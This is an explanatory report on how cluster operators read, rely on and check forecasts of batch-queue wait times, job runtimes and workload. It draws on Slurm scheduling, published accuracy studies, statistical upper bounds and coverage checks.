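# How operators of computing clusters use and trust forecasts of queues and workload

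## What operators decide and what forecasting tools tell them

Forecasting tools for shared computing systems predict how long a job will wait before it starts, how long it will run, and how much processing power and memory people will want tomorrow or next year. Operators are the people who act on these predictions, and they include cluster administrators, on-call engineers, capacity planners, and service owners. People who only submit jobs are users.

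An administrator at a university cluster might see a forecast on Tuesday afternoon that every machine will be busy by Wednesday noon, when a research group has to finish a set of simulations by Thursday. The administrator can rent machines from a commercial cloud provider that night or leave the simulations in the local queue. The group will probably miss its deadline if the forecast is right and nobody rents, but if the forecast is wrong and the administrator rents, the university pays for cloud machines while its own stand idle. *Predicting runtime and resource utilization of jobs* lists moving jobs to the cloud to avoid a long queue among the uses of better runtime predictions. To make that choice, the administrator also needs to know how often such forecasts come true and how serious a missed deadline would be.

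### Queues and services

In a batch cluster, a user submits a job with a request for a number of nodes (individual computers) and a time limit, and a scheduler holds the job in a queue until enough nodes are free to start it. The time limit also serves as the user's estimate of the runtime. Users usually set it longer than they expect to need, because the scheduler kills any job that exceeds it.

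Slurm, a scheduler that many research clusters run, scores each waiting job and starts the highest-scoring one that fits. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a study of how UK research facilities share out computing time, gives the score as a weighted sum of terms including the time the job has waited, its owner's recent usage (heavy use lowers the score), its service tier, its size and the partition, or section of the cluster, that it requests. Administrators set the weights. A job that arrives tomorrow can overtake one that is waiting today, so the time a job will spend in the queue, which a wait-time forecast predicts, depends partly on jobs that nobody has submitted yet.

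Backfilling changes the order again. Suppose a cluster has ten nodes, six of them busy for another three hours, and the job at the head of the queue needs eight. The scheduler reserves eight nodes for that job at hour three. Until then, backfilling lets it start smaller jobs on the four idle nodes, provided they don't delay the job with the reservation. A four-node job with a two-hour limit can start because it will finish before hour three. If its limit were four hours, it would have to wait, because only six nodes would be free at hour three. A two-node job with a four-hour limit could still start, because it would leave eight nodes free. As Whitton, Jones and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are We There Yet?*, the method needs users' runtime estimates and a schedule of future starts that the scheduler builds from them. That schedule provides an expected start time for any job, but the runtime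 estimates are often wrong, which makes the expected start times inaccurate too.

*CQTwin* (Xu, Kurkure and colleagues, 2026) reports that Polaris, a 560-node machine at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, received 147,513 jobs in 2023, and that about nine in ten finished within an hour. Polaris received 420 new jobs on an average day and more than 1,250 on some days.

Unlike a batch cluster, a cloud service runs its programs in virtual machines, software copies of a computer that share one physical machine and stay up for weeks. *Capelin* (Andreadis, Mastenbroek and colleagues, 2021), a study of how data centers plan their capacity, analyzed records from a private cloud provider whose virtual machines lasted 20 days on average. When demand on a cloud service rises, programs compete for the same processors and may all slow down. Providers guard against this with spare capacity, and the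 processors in those records were busy only 5.6% of the time. Because a shortage slows responses rather than making jobs wait, as it would in a batch cluster, operators of a cloud service have little use for a wait-time forecast. They want a workload forecast, which predicts future demand, measured in processors, memory or requests served.

### Which forecast serves which decision

| Decision | Forecast that serves it | Result if the forecast is too low |
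|---|---|---|
| Where to send a job | Wait time at each cluster or partition; runtime | The job finishes later than it would have elsewhere |
| When to drain nodes | Remaining runtime of the jobs on them | Maintenance starts late or cuts jobs short |
| How much capacity to hold | Workload over the coming hours or weeks | Queues lengthen, or a service slows |
| How much to allocate to each program | The program's own processor and memory use | The program slows or runs out of memory |
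| What to buy | Workload over the coming years | A shortage that lasts until the next delivery |

An operator who uses wait forecasts to move jobs between clusters has to choose a rule for acting on them. The choice of rule made a large difference when Zachariadis and colleagues simulated two clusters, A nearly idle and B busy. With no transfers, jobs waited 127.8 minutes on average. When a broker sent each job wherever it would finish soonest by the current estimate, the average fell to 4.0 minutes, but the broker moved 5,974 jobs from A to B as well as 13,402 from B to A. A stricter rule, which allowed a transfer only if the receiving cluster had capacity to spare, cut the transfers from A to B to 1,748, but the average wait was 9.0 minutes. The workloads were synthetic, and the simulation did not measure harm to the receiving cluster's own users.

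Operators drain a node, usually before maintenance, by giving it no new jobs and letting the current ones finish. CQTwin, a simulator built by Xu and colleagues, can rank possible maintenance windows by the delay each would cause. Its projections include only the jobs already in the system and assume that no others arrive, so Xu and colleagues call a projection "a reference outcome rather than a prediction". On a machine where the number of new jobs can triple from one day to the next, an operator who treats a projection as a forecast will expect too short a queue.

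Holding capacity and allocating it to programs are closely related. Right-sizing means setting a program's allocation close to its forecast use, which frees the rest for other work. Whoever pays for the hardware wants the savings, but the program's owner bears most of the risk if the forecast is too low, so they have different reasons to accept the forecast.

Operators need the longest forecasts when they buy machines. Andreadis and colleagues found that commercial providers take four to five months to get from the start of planning to working machines, and scientific facilities usually take a year to a year and a half. The machines then stay in use for about five years. Planners wanted help deciding how much to buy, when to buy it, how long a lease to sign, and how long to run old and new hardware side by side. They also wanted help deciding whether to grant a user's special request before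 they replied to the user.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is what people do

The terms for judging how people use such tools come from research on automation in aircraft, process control and similar settings. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, so an operator who follows a forecast relies on it, whatever attitude they report. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it.

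In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley use "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it. The corresponding terms in this report are over-reliance, which is following the tool when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley also use "abuse" for cases where designers or managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people who remain responsible for it.

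Operators can easily rely on a forecast they don't trust. For example, an on-call engineer may distrust a workload forecast because three of its last four alarms were false. When it predicts another shortage, the engineer estimates a one-in-four chance that it is right. An outage would cost the company about $20,000, so ignoring the alarm carries an expected loss of $5,000. The engineer rents extra machines for $500, which is a good decision despite the distrust. A planner may also trust a forecast but do nothing because there is no money left in the budget. Records of operators' decisions therefore show reliance better than surveys of trust do.

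Appropriate reliance means following the tool when that gives the better *expected* result, and only then. If no shortage comes, following the forecast counts as over-reliance on that night taken alone, yet the engineer's choice was sound given what anyone could know. Judging reliance therefore requires a series of forecasts with their outcomes, and some knowledge of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

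### What operators report doing

The seven interviews by Andreadis and colleagues give the most detailed account of capacity planners at work. Two interviewees came from commercial cloud providers and five from national computing facilities, and their roles ranged from hardware engineer to board member. None of their organizations had a dedicated planning tool. Planners looked at plots of past usage, most often in Grafana, a general-purpose dashboard program, and one facility worked mainly from spreadsheets. Most interviewees said the process involves a lot of guesswork. An executive board made the final decision.

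Interviewees gave two reasons for avoiding the planning tools on the market. The tools tend to cover one vendor's platform or one layer of the system, so they give misleading answers for a mixed installation. They also cost too much, partly because vendors bundle them with features that planners do not want. Only the first reason concerns trust, since a planner who objects to the price might still think the tool accurate.

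In three of the seven interviews, planners asked for tools that would let them rely less on intuition. Most of all, they wanted to query the tool themselves. They could wait at most two weeks for an answer, but preferred to have it during the planning meeting. One planner suggested getting a rough estimate first and a more accurate one by the next meeting.

Andreadis and colleagues also found no structured record of past planning errors. One interviewee thought that slightly wrong plans were constant, while another thought that errors were infrequent. Two opinions seem to me too few to settle which is closer to the truth, and the organizations could not settle it either without records. Nor could their planners compare the accuracy of a tool's forecasts with that of the committee's guesses.

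The guesswork probably leads to worse decisions. In simulations by Andreadis and colleagues, choices that looked reasonable were 1.5 to 2 times worse than the best one in performance or energy use.

Supercomputing centers were at a similar stage then. For *Global Experiences with HPC Operational Data Measurement, Collection and Analysis*, Ott, Shin and colleagues surveyed eight large high-performance computing (HPC) sites in 2018 and 2019. They found that people still inspected the data themselves and that machine learning was mostly at the research stage. In *Operational Data Analytics in Practice*, Netti, Ott and colleagues (2021) reported that accounts of such analytics in production were still hard to find.

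The 2026 interviews in the UK suggest that measurement remains the weak point. Zachariadis and colleagues spoke to seven organizations between February and June: five that run facilities or allocate time on them, a public funder and a government department. People at three of the seven independently said that current scheduling rules work fairly well but nobody knows how far they are from the optimum. Operators said they measure too little. Facilities mostly record the processors a job reserves, whether or not it keeps them busy, and users pad their time requests. A workload forecast trained on these records will predict what jobs reserve, which may be well above what they need.

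The team asked for job logs to test its ideas, but no UK facility could release them on workable terms in time, so it used public records from a cluster at Purdue University in the United States. That cluster was quiet, and average waits ranged from about two to five minutes across the scheduling rules. Under a heavy synthetic load, they ranged from 81 to 113 minutes. Forecasts that inform scheduling are also likely to matter most when a cluster is crowded.

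### Many predictors, few tools

Researchers have worked on queue prediction for more than 25 years. Duplyakin (2024), of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, lists fourteen papers published from 1999 to 2023. For *Tandem Predictions for HPC Jobs* (2025), Duplyakin and co-authors reviewed this literature and the software that leading facilities support, and were surprised to find no practical solution ready to adopt. They attribute this to too little work on user interfaces and a lack of consensus among researchers on how to solve the problem. Both explanations are their interpretation, since they did not ask facilities about their reasons for adopting nothing.

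Pochelu, Cartiaux and Schleich (2026), in *What Artificial Intelligence can do for High-Performance Computing systems?*, found that scheduling was the most active area among the 74 papers they reviewed, but that simple rules often remain easier to deploy and maintain than learned predictors. A learned predictor needs clean data, tuning, and someone to notice when the workload no longer resembles the data it was trained on. *COMPASS* (Lahiry, Banday and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on decision support from 1995 to 2025. It reports that existing tools may include uncertainty, but they don't provide the evidence behind a suggestion or guidance for cases where the data support no suggestion.

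The information users get in practice can be simple. ICER's *Checklist to Improve Your Job's Scheduling Time*, from the computing center at Michigan State University, directs them to the average queue time of the last 100 completed jobs of a similar type. This average is easy to understand and maintain, but because it summarizes the past, it can mislead when the queue suddenly doubles.

CQTwin's dashboard gives a plain-language explanation of why a job is waiting and shows a confidence indicator with the estimated wait. As of October 2026, it ran on recorded events and had no validated connection to a live scheduler. Xu and colleagues tested its fidelity, speed and overhead but did not study how operators use it.

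### Direct and borrowed evidence

Direct evidence on compute operators thus consists mostly of interviews about planning and allocation. *HPCClusterScape* (2023) also reports interviews with operators and researchers, who had used its dashboard for clusters that train AI models, but these were about monitoring rather than forecasts. Uptime Institute (2026), which surveys data-center operators every year, found that they trust AI most in lower-risk uses such as sensor analysis and predictive maintenance. The press release, published by 01net as *Uptime Institute 16th Annual 2026 Global Data Center Survey* (2026), contrasts these uses with autonomous control and notes growing concern about capacity forecasting. The survey measures attitudes, and it covers buildings, power and cooling more than job queues.

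None of these studies recorded which forecasts operators followed or rejected and how each case turned out, so that evidence has to come from laboratory experiments and other fields where people work with forecasts. It applies better to some cluster forecasts than to others. An administrator learns within hours whether a wait-time forecast was right, as a weather forecaster does within a day, but a planner may wait years to learn whether a purchase was right. Unlike the weather, queues also react to forecasts. If a tool shows everyone the same short queue and enough people move their jobs there, the queue grows and the forecast turns out wrong.

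## Reading a wait-time or workload forecast

Most clusters that run Slurm produce a wait-time forecast. The command `squeue --start` prints expected start times for waiting jobs, which come from the scheduler's backfilling plan. An operator who knows how that plan works can tell when to believe them. The evidence on the forecast's accuracy comes from job logs, simulations and computing centers' help pages, with hardly any from watching operators read forecasts.

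### How a scheduler estimates a start time

The *Scheduling Configuration Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, describes how the backfill program estimates when a job will start. The program first uses the time limits of the running jobs to work out when each will end. It then goes through the waiting jobs in order of priority. For each one, it finds the earliest time enough nodes will be free and reserves them for the job's expected runtime, which is also taken from its time limit. The start of that reservation is the job's expected start time. By default, the program makes a new plan every 30 seconds, tests up to 100 waiting jobs and looks one day ahead.

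In the ten-node cluster from the earlier example, six nodes are busy for up to three more hours, and job A, at the head of the queue, has eight nodes reserved from hour three. If A's time limit is five hours, its reservation ends at hour eight. Job B needs four nodes for up to six hours. It can't start on the four idle nodes because A needs two of them at hour three, so B's expected start is hour eight.

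If the running jobs end after half an hour and A needs only one hour, B starts after an hour and a half. If the jobs instead use their full limits, but a new job that needs all ten nodes for twelve hours arrives and ranks between A and B, B's expected start moves from hour eight to hour twenty.

*When will my job start?*, a help page from Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC), warns users that the estimated start time holds only if every job runs for exactly its requested time, no higher-priority job arrives, and the number of working nodes stays the same. On NSC's machines, the first two conditions often fail, while the third rarely matters much. NSC concludes that the estimate is accurate only for the few jobs at the top of the queue. Jobs further down may show no start time because the scheduler starts a new round before it reaches them. A blank therefore usually means that the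 job has a low priority or was submitted very recently.

When one job finishes early, a smaller job can start later than planned. *How busy is the cluster?*, from Aalto Scientific Computing at a Finnish university, notes that the early finish may let a higher-priority job start sooner, on nodes that the smaller job would otherwise have used for backfilling.

Estimated waits can be far too long or far too short. In *estimate queue time using 'sbatch --test-only'*, a message to the Slurm users' mailing list, Li (2021) reported eight trials of a command that estimates a job's start time before the user submits it. The command estimated a wait of 55 hours for a ten-minute job on one node of Stampede2, in Texas, but the job started in under three minutes. It estimated no wait for a one-hour job on four nodes at Indiana University, but that job started after 22 minutes.

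Eight trials are too few to show how common such errors are. *Predicting batch queue job wait times for informed scheduling* (Brown, Gibb and colleagues, 2022) provides a better measure, based on two weeks of jobs on two British machines, the national supercomputer ARCHER2 and Cirrus, a smaller system that runs many short jobs. Slurm's first estimate was within ten minutes of the actual start for 20% of jobs on ARCHER2 and fewer than 1% on Cirrus. It was within an hour for 58% and 4%. The estimate was later than the actual start in 60% of cases on ARCHER2 and 96% on Cirrus.

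Slurm revises its estimates as it updates its schedule, and 83% of jobs on ARCHER2 received more than one estimate. The most accurate estimate for each job can be identified only afterwards, and even that one was accurate to within ten minutes for only 31% of jobs on ARCHER2 and 4% on Cirrus.

### Why users' runtime estimates stay poor

On ARCHER2, users' time limits were about eight times as long as their jobs ran, and on Cirrus about six times. Users are usually thought to know roughly how long a job will run and to pad the limit so the job isn't killed. Start times were nevertheless better on ARCHER2, so long limits can't be the whole explanation. Brown and colleagues attribute the difference to the many small, short jobs on Cirrus.

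Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004), in *Are User Runtime Estimates Inherently Inaccurate?*, tested that account by asking users of a supercomputer in San Diego for estimates that would not put their jobs at risk, and offering a reward for accuracy. About half of the users gave a better estimate than before, but average accuracy hardly changed. Lee's thesis, *On the user-scheduler relationship in high-performance computing*, reports an average inaccuracy of 61% before and 57% after. Many users don't seem to know how long their jobs will run.

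Users also tend to choose their runtime estimates from a short list of round numbers. Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson (2006), in *Modeling user runtime estimates*, found that about 90% of jobs used the same 20 or so values. Brown and colleagues found that overestimates on their machines most often came from users choosing a default limit, such as an hour or a day. A scheduler can't distinguish a five-minute job from a twenty-hour one if both have a limit of one day. Asking users to estimate more carefully is therefore unlikely to improve start times much.

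Researchers have tried replacing users' runtime estimates with learned ones. *Duration-Informed Workload Scheduler* (2026) reports that this cut waiting time by 11% in a simulation. But in *TARE*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that users estimated better than the model for the tenth of jobs that used the most node time, which accounted for 81% to 87% of all usage. The study used records from three large American machines and scored each estimate by its ratio to the actual runtime, so that an estimate of double or half the actual runtime scored 0.5. For the jobs that used the most node time, users scored 0.50 to 0.77 and the model 0.47 to 0.64. Averaged over all jobs, the model did better, scoring 0.51 to 0.67 compared with 0.27 to 0.59 for users.

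The model's estimates for those large jobs were also too short 73% to 78% of the time, compared with 26% to 34% for users' own estimates. An operator who drains nodes using such a forecast would often find jobs still running when maintenance should begin. These figures probably overstate the problem, because Xiao and colleagues picked the largest jobs by actual usage, and a group chosen that way will contain many jobs that ran longer than anyone would have forecast. Users' estimates still had an advantage when the team selected jobs by the nodes and time requested, which an operator knows in advance. In a replay of four queues, a scheduler that used the model's estimates for most jobs and users' estimates for the largest tenth cut average waits by up to 8%.

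### Learned forecasts of the wait itself

A learned wait-time forecast uses patterns from past jobs instead of the scheduler's plan. Brown and colleagues first averaged the waits of the ten past jobs most like the new one. They then added the state of the queue, including how much work the running and waiting jobs still had to do. Nobody knows that amount in advance, so they drew random runtimes for those jobs, based on how past runtimes had compared with their time limits, and made a forecast from each of a hundred draws. The average of the hundred forecasts is the expected wait, and their spread shows how uncertain it is. When the spread is wide, Brown and colleagues suggest submitting urgent work to several machines and using whichever result comes first.

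Their final model predicted the start time to within a minute for about 65% of jobs on ARCHER2 and 76% on Cirrus. They calculated that this was 3.8 and 18 times better, respectively, than Slurm's best estimates.

The Cirrus figure needs careful interpretation because about 60% of jobs there started within ten seconds. A program that always predicted an immediate start would have been right to within a minute for at least that share of jobs. Many of these fast-starting jobs may have begun before Slurm had given them any estimate, in which case the two success rates describe different sets of jobs. Operators mostly want to know about the roughly 40% of jobs that waited longer.

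Those results date from 2022. More recently, *Are We There Yet?*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported wait estimates 4.1 times better than the scheduler's on simulated data based on real job records. Earlier in that work, the researchers trained the models on two years of records from Grizzly, a medium-sized cluster at the laboratory. The gain on a live machine may be smaller, because a simulation leaves out events such as staff raising a job's priority before a demonstration or taking a rack offline without warning. *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (2026), a review of research on urgent computing, calls learned wait forecasts promising but counts users' habit of giving maximum runtimes among the most significant obstacles.

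At the University of South Carolina, users already see forecasts from machine-learning models as soon as they submit a job. Zhou, Elgar and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperion*, built the models from records of 4.9 million jobs, using 70% for training and 30% for testing. They measured accuracy by R-squared, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always predicting the average. Their wait-time model reached 0.87 with the submission time and 0.33 without it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to quiet hours and to deadlines for papers and grants. It may also arise because jobs submitted at almost the same moment wait in the same queue. If the model was trained on jobs submitted just before and just after the test jobs, it had information that it will not have for future jobs, and 0.87 is too optimistic.

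Jobs submitted together can have closely linked waiting times. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (Garénaux and Bodin, 2026) analyzes two weeks of records, from October 2025 and March 2026, on the French supercomputer Jean Zay. Users often submit bursts of identical jobs, and fewer than 150 bursts of more than 100 jobs each made up over half of the workload. For more than 40% of all jobs, the wait rose almost linearly with the job's place in its burst (a correlation above 0.8).

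A limit on how much one user can run at a time would produce this pattern. If the limit is ten jobs and each takes an hour, the first job in a burst starts at once and the 45th waits four hours, even on an empty machine. Slurm's penalty for heavy recent use fades too slowly to explain the pattern. On Jean Zay it takes 14 days to fade by half, and the delays within bursts disappeared much faster. Garénaux and Bodin infer that a separate mechanism holds back bulk submissions.

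Bursts make simple averages misleading. ICER reports the average queue time of the last 100 similar jobs, and all 100 could come from one person's burst. When Garénaux and Bodin removed the bursts from their records, most of the long waits disappeared, and roughly half of the remaining jobs started within 45 seconds.

### Mean, median, bound and interval

Two forecasts for the same job can differ widely and both be right, because they estimate different quantities. Suppose 60 of the last 100 similar jobs waited five minutes, 30 waited an hour and 10 waited twenty hours.

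| Figure | Question it answers | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | How much waiting will many such jobs add up to, per job? | 141 minutes |
| Median | By when is the job as likely as not to have started? | 5 minutes |
| Upper bound (0.95 quantile) | By when will the job almost certainly have started? | 20 hours |
| 90% prediction interval | Between which times will the start probably fall? | 5 minutes to 20 hours |

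None of the 100 jobs waited close to the mean of 141 minutes. The mean is still the right figure for an administrator choosing between two clusters for thousands of jobs, since it reflects the total delay. A research group with one simulation to finish before a deadline needs the upper bound of the forecast. The lower bound matters to someone who must have the input data in place before the job starts. *Quantifying Uncertainty in HPC Job Queue Time Predictions* (2024) describes a way to add both bounds to a learned model's output.

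Brevik, Nurmi and Wolski give a more extreme example in *Predicting Bounds on Queuing Delay for Batch-scheduled Parallel Machines* (2006). They consider it realistic for a batch queue to have a mean wait of 24 hours and a 75% chance that a job starts within 15 minutes. For both to be true, the remaining quarter of jobs must wait about four days on average.

Slurm's expected start time is when the job would start if everything went according to plan. It has no probability attached and is none of these four figures. It would be close to an upper bound if no higher-priority job arrived, because jobs can finish early but can't run much past their time limits.

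### An upper bound from 59 past waits

Brevik and colleagues developed the Binomial Method Batch Predictor (BMBP), which computes an upper bound on a job's wait from past waits alone. It needs no runtime estimates or knowledge of the scheduler's rules.

Nobody knows the true 0.95 quantile of the waits in a queue, but by definition any one wait has a 0.95 chance of falling below it. If the waits are independent, the chance that 59 of them all fall below it is

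0.95^59 ≈ 0.049.

The longest of 59 independent waits is an upper bound on the 0.95 quantile with 95% confidence. The chance that all 59 fall below the quantile is 0.95^59, or about 0.048, so the longest wait reaches it in just over 95% of cases. Fifty-eight waits are too few, because 0.95^58 is about 0.051.

A longer history gives a tighter bound. The number of waits above the quantile follows a binomial distribution, so with *n* past waits the *k*th longest will serve as the bound, provided that

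Σ C(*n*, *j*) × 0.05^*j* × 0.95^(*n*−*j*) ≤ 0.05, summed over *j* from 0 to *k*−1.

The left side is the chance that fewer than *k* waits exceed the quantile. The second longest wait is enough with 93 waits, and the 39th longest is enough with 1,000.

The two 95% figures here have different meanings. The quantile sets how often a job may wait longer than the value. The confidence level sets how often the method, applied to many histories, will produce a value that is high enough. The Santa Barbara group found that most administrators they talked to had opinions about the quantile, but that the confidence level meant less to them. In practice, the confidence level adds a margin of safety. The next wait has a 59/60 chance, or about 98%, of staying under the longest of the previous 59 waits, because each of the 60 is equally likely to be the longest.

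Raising 0.95 to the 59th power assumes that the 59 waits are independent. If they all came from one burst and rose and fell together, an operator would learn little more from them than from a single wait, and the chance that they all fall below the quantile would be close to 0.95 instead of 0.049. Brevik and colleagues acknowledge that real waits are not independent, but argue that the bound will still hold for the right share of jobs in the long run, much as a coin that tends to repeat its last result still comes up heads half the time over thousands of tosses. This is more reassuring to an administrator who oversees thousands of jobs than to a group with one deadline, because the misses will tend to come close together.

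The method also needs a stable queue, because otherwise past waits are a poor guide to future ones. If waits are independent, three in a row above the quantile would occur by chance about once in 8,000 waits, so Brevik and colleagues' program treats such a run as evidence that the queue has changed and discards all but the latest 59 waits. It requires a longer run if successive waits in a queue resemble each other.

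In tests, at least 95% of waits stayed under the BMBP bound in 51 of 55 sets of jobs from seven machines. *QBETS* (Nurmi, Brevik and Wolski, 2007) then added two features: one groups jobs with similar requests and the other detects probable outages. Its tests show how much the basic calculation depends on a stable queue and comparable jobs. The basic calculation reached 95% in only 6 of 25 queues when applied to each queue's whole history, but in 22 with the check for changes and the two new features.

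The bound performed worst on a cluster called Dante, where waits spiked suddenly and only 80% stayed under the bound. A long wait enters the history only when the job starts, so everyone who submits a job in the meantime gets a bound based on the calm period before the spike. Operators should therefore trust such a bound least in the first hours of a sudden backlog.

QBETS also surprised one administrator, who had believed that her cluster's settings favored jobs with many processors. The forecasts showed that requested runtime mattered far more, probably because short jobs are easier to backfill, and that users were getting around the policy by submitting small jobs.

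### Horizon and peaks in workload forecasts

The horizon of a workload forecast is how far ahead it predicts. It has to be at least as long as the operator needs to respond. A forecast for the next ten minutes helps an engineer who can start a virtual machine in two, but it's no use to a planner whose hardware takes five months to arrive. Forecasts usually get worse as the horizon grows, so a tool that is accurate one hour ahead may not be accurate one month ahead.

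Operators also need to know what period each number covers. Suppose a service receives 100 requests per second for 50 minutes of each hour and 400 per second for the other ten. A forecast of the hourly mean, 150, would be exactly right, but an engineer who provided capacity for 200 would still have an overloaded service for ten minutes. The mean is enough for someone who pays for computing by the hour, but keeping a service responsive requires a forecast of the busiest minute.

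If a tool gives a separate 95% upper bound for each hour, the actual value has a 5% chance of exceeding the bound in any given hour. If the hours were independent, the chance of exceeding at least one bound in a day would be 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%. Neighboring hours are similar in practice, which lowers the figure, but the hourly bounds together still don't provide 95% confidence for the whole day.

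Demand also depends on how well the system performs. Shmueli and Feitelson, in *Uncovering the Effect of System Performance on User Behavior* (2007), studied records from five parallel machines to see what people did after a job finished. On one machine, when a job had taken up to five minutes from submission to completion, users submitted another within twenty minutes 72% of the time. When it had taken five to fifteen minutes, they did so 55% of the time. The pattern was similar on all five machines. The total time mattered much more than how it compared with the job's runtime.

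These are correlations, and people who run longer jobs may work differently anyway. But if slow responses do discourage users, the records of a crowded cluster understate what people would submit to a faster one. A planner who buys machines to meet the recorded demand may find that they fill up sooner than forecast.

### Why bounds do not add up

Capacity planners often have a forecast for each service and want one for the whole cluster. Means can simply be added, but bounds can't.

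If ten independent services each have a normally distributed load with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the 95% upper bound for one service is 100 + 1.645 × 10, or about 116.4, and the ten bounds add up to about 1,164. But the services will rarely all run high at once. Variances of independent loads add, so the standard deviation of the total is 10 × √10, or about 31.6, and its 95% upper bound is 1,000 + 1.645 × 31.6, or about 1,052. A planner who adds up the separate bounds therefore buys about 112 more units of capacity than needed to keep the chance of exceeding it at 5%. The chance that the total load exceeds 1,164 is about one in ten million.

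The saving depends on how independent the loads are. If all ten rise and fall together, the bound on the total is the full 1,164. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, it is about 1,122. Loads from services that share customers, or from research groups that share a conference deadline, will be somewhere between fully independent and fully correlated.

Adding bounds can also give too low a figure when loads are usually steady but occasionally jump. Suppose each of ten independent services uses 100 units in 96% of hours and 500 in the other 4%. The 0.95 quantile for each service is 100, because the jumps are too rare to affect it, and the ten quantiles add up to 1,000. But at least one service jumps in about a third of hours, and the 0.95 quantile of the total is 1,800. A planner can avoid both errors by forecasting the total directly from records of past totals.

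## Checking whether a forecast's stated probabilities hold

If a tool gives 90% prediction intervals, about nine in ten outcomes should fall inside them. An operator can check this using only logged forecasts, the times the tool made them, and the outcomes. The evidence on how such checks turn out comes from researchers replaying job logs and cloud records, not from observing operators.

### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

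Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside the stated intervals. For an upper bound, it is the share that stayed at or below the bound.

A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies at every level. For quantiles, a share τ of outcomes should fall at or below the forecast τ quantile, whether τ is 0.5, 0.9 or 0.95. For start times, a fifth of the jobs given a 20% chance of starting within an hour should do so. A tool can have the right coverage at 90% and still be badly calibrated at 50%, so operators should check the level they act on.

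Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are, usually measured by their average width. It depends only on the forecasts, not the outcomes. Correct coverage is easy to achieve without sharpness, but the resulting forecasts are of little use for planning. If every job starts within a year, a tool could reach 90% coverage by giving nine jobs in ten an interval from zero to a year and the tenth an interval from 500 to 501 days.

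### Counting coverage in the logs

The check has four steps:

1. Collect forecasts that the tool made before the outcome. Slurm revises its estimates as a job waits, so the operator has to pick one moment, such as submission, and use the forecast from that moment for every job.
2. Count how many outcomes fell inside their intervals. A job that is still waiting after its upper bound has passed is already a miss. Leaving out unfinished waits removes the longest ones and makes coverage look better than it is.
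3. Repeat the count for each queue and for small and large jobs.
4. Compare interval widths, but only between tools whose coverage is close to the stated level.

If nobody saved the forecasts, the operator can replay the log in time order. Nurmi and colleagues did this for eleven machines in 2007. Their simulator made a forecast as each job arrived and gave the predictor that job's wait only after the job had left the queue. A replay also has to leave out anything unknown at submission, such as how much memory the job later used. A replay can't show how people would have changed their jobs in response to the forecasts.

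Suppose an operator collects 200 forecasts with 90% intervals, and 168 of the waits fall inside. Coverage is 84%. If the true rate were 90%, the standard error of the observed share would be

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. The result is 6 points low, which is nearly three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. Splitting the jobs by size shows where the problem lies.

| Jobs | Number | Inside the interval | Coverage | Distance from 90% |
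|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 168 | 84% | 2.8 standard errors below |
| Small | 150 | 138 | 92% | 0.8 standard errors above |
| Large | 50 | 30 | 60% | 7.1 standard errors below |

The intervals have the stated coverage for small jobs but too little for large ones. An operator who looked only at overall coverage might widen every interval a little, which would make the intervals for small jobs unnecessarily wide and still leave those for large jobs with too little coverage.

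Operators have to group jobs by what was known at submission. Suppose every job in a queue gets the same correct 95% upper bound on its wait. The 5% of jobs that exceed the bound are the ones that waited longest, so about half of the longest tenth of waits will exceed it. An operator who grouped jobs by their actual waits would conclude that the tool fails on long waits, although its bounds are correct. Grouping by requested size instead of actual use loses little. In four queues that Xiao and colleagues studied, the tenth of jobs with the largest requests (nodes multiplied by time limit) included 80% to 91% of the jobs in the top tenth by actual use.

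Splitting jobs into too many groups can produce false alarms. Among twenty groups, one will probably be about two standard errors off by chance alone, so a surprising result in one small group needs checking on later jobs.

### Why 200 jobs can be worth 20

The standard error above treats each job as an independent test, but near-identical jobs that a user submits in a burst tend to wait together, so if the interval misses one, it will often miss the rest. If the 200 jobs came in 20 bursts of about ten, and the intervals within each burst either all hit or all missed, the operator would have only 20 independent tests. The standard error would then be 6.7 points, and coverage of 84% would be less than one standard error below the stated level.

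Real bursts are usually somewhere in between. For bursts of *m* jobs each, *n* jobs are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between hits within a burst. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.5, 200 jobs are worth about 36, and 84% is 1.2 standard errors low.

The shortfall for large jobs is harder to attribute to chance. Suppose those 50 jobs came in ten bursts of five, and the intervals covered either all or none of the jobs in each burst. The intervals would then have covered only six of the ten bursts. If true coverage were 90%, the chance of covering six or fewer would be about 1.3%.

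An operator who doesn't want to estimate ρ can keep one randomly chosen job from each burst and count again, or calculate coverage separately for each week and see how much it varies. If weekly coverage ranges from 70% to 98%, a 6-point difference over a short period means little.

### One score for coverage and width

Comparing two tools is hard when one has better coverage and the other has narrower intervals. The pinball loss combines both in one number. For a forecast *q* of the τ quantile and an outcome *y*, the loss is

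τ(*y* − *q*) if *y* ≥ *q*, and (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*) if *y* < *q*.

If the 0.95 upper bound on a job's wait is 60 minutes, a job that waits 100 minutes adds a loss of 0.95 × 40 = 38, while a job that waits 20 minutes adds 0.05 × 40 = 2. Each minute above the bound therefore adds 19 times as much loss as each minute below it.

The average loss is lowest when *q* is the true quantile. Raising *q* by one minute adds 1 − τ to the total loss for each outcome below it and subtracts τ for each outcome above it. These changes cancel out when a share τ of outcomes lies below *q*. A tool therefore scores worse if it sets its bounds too high or too low.

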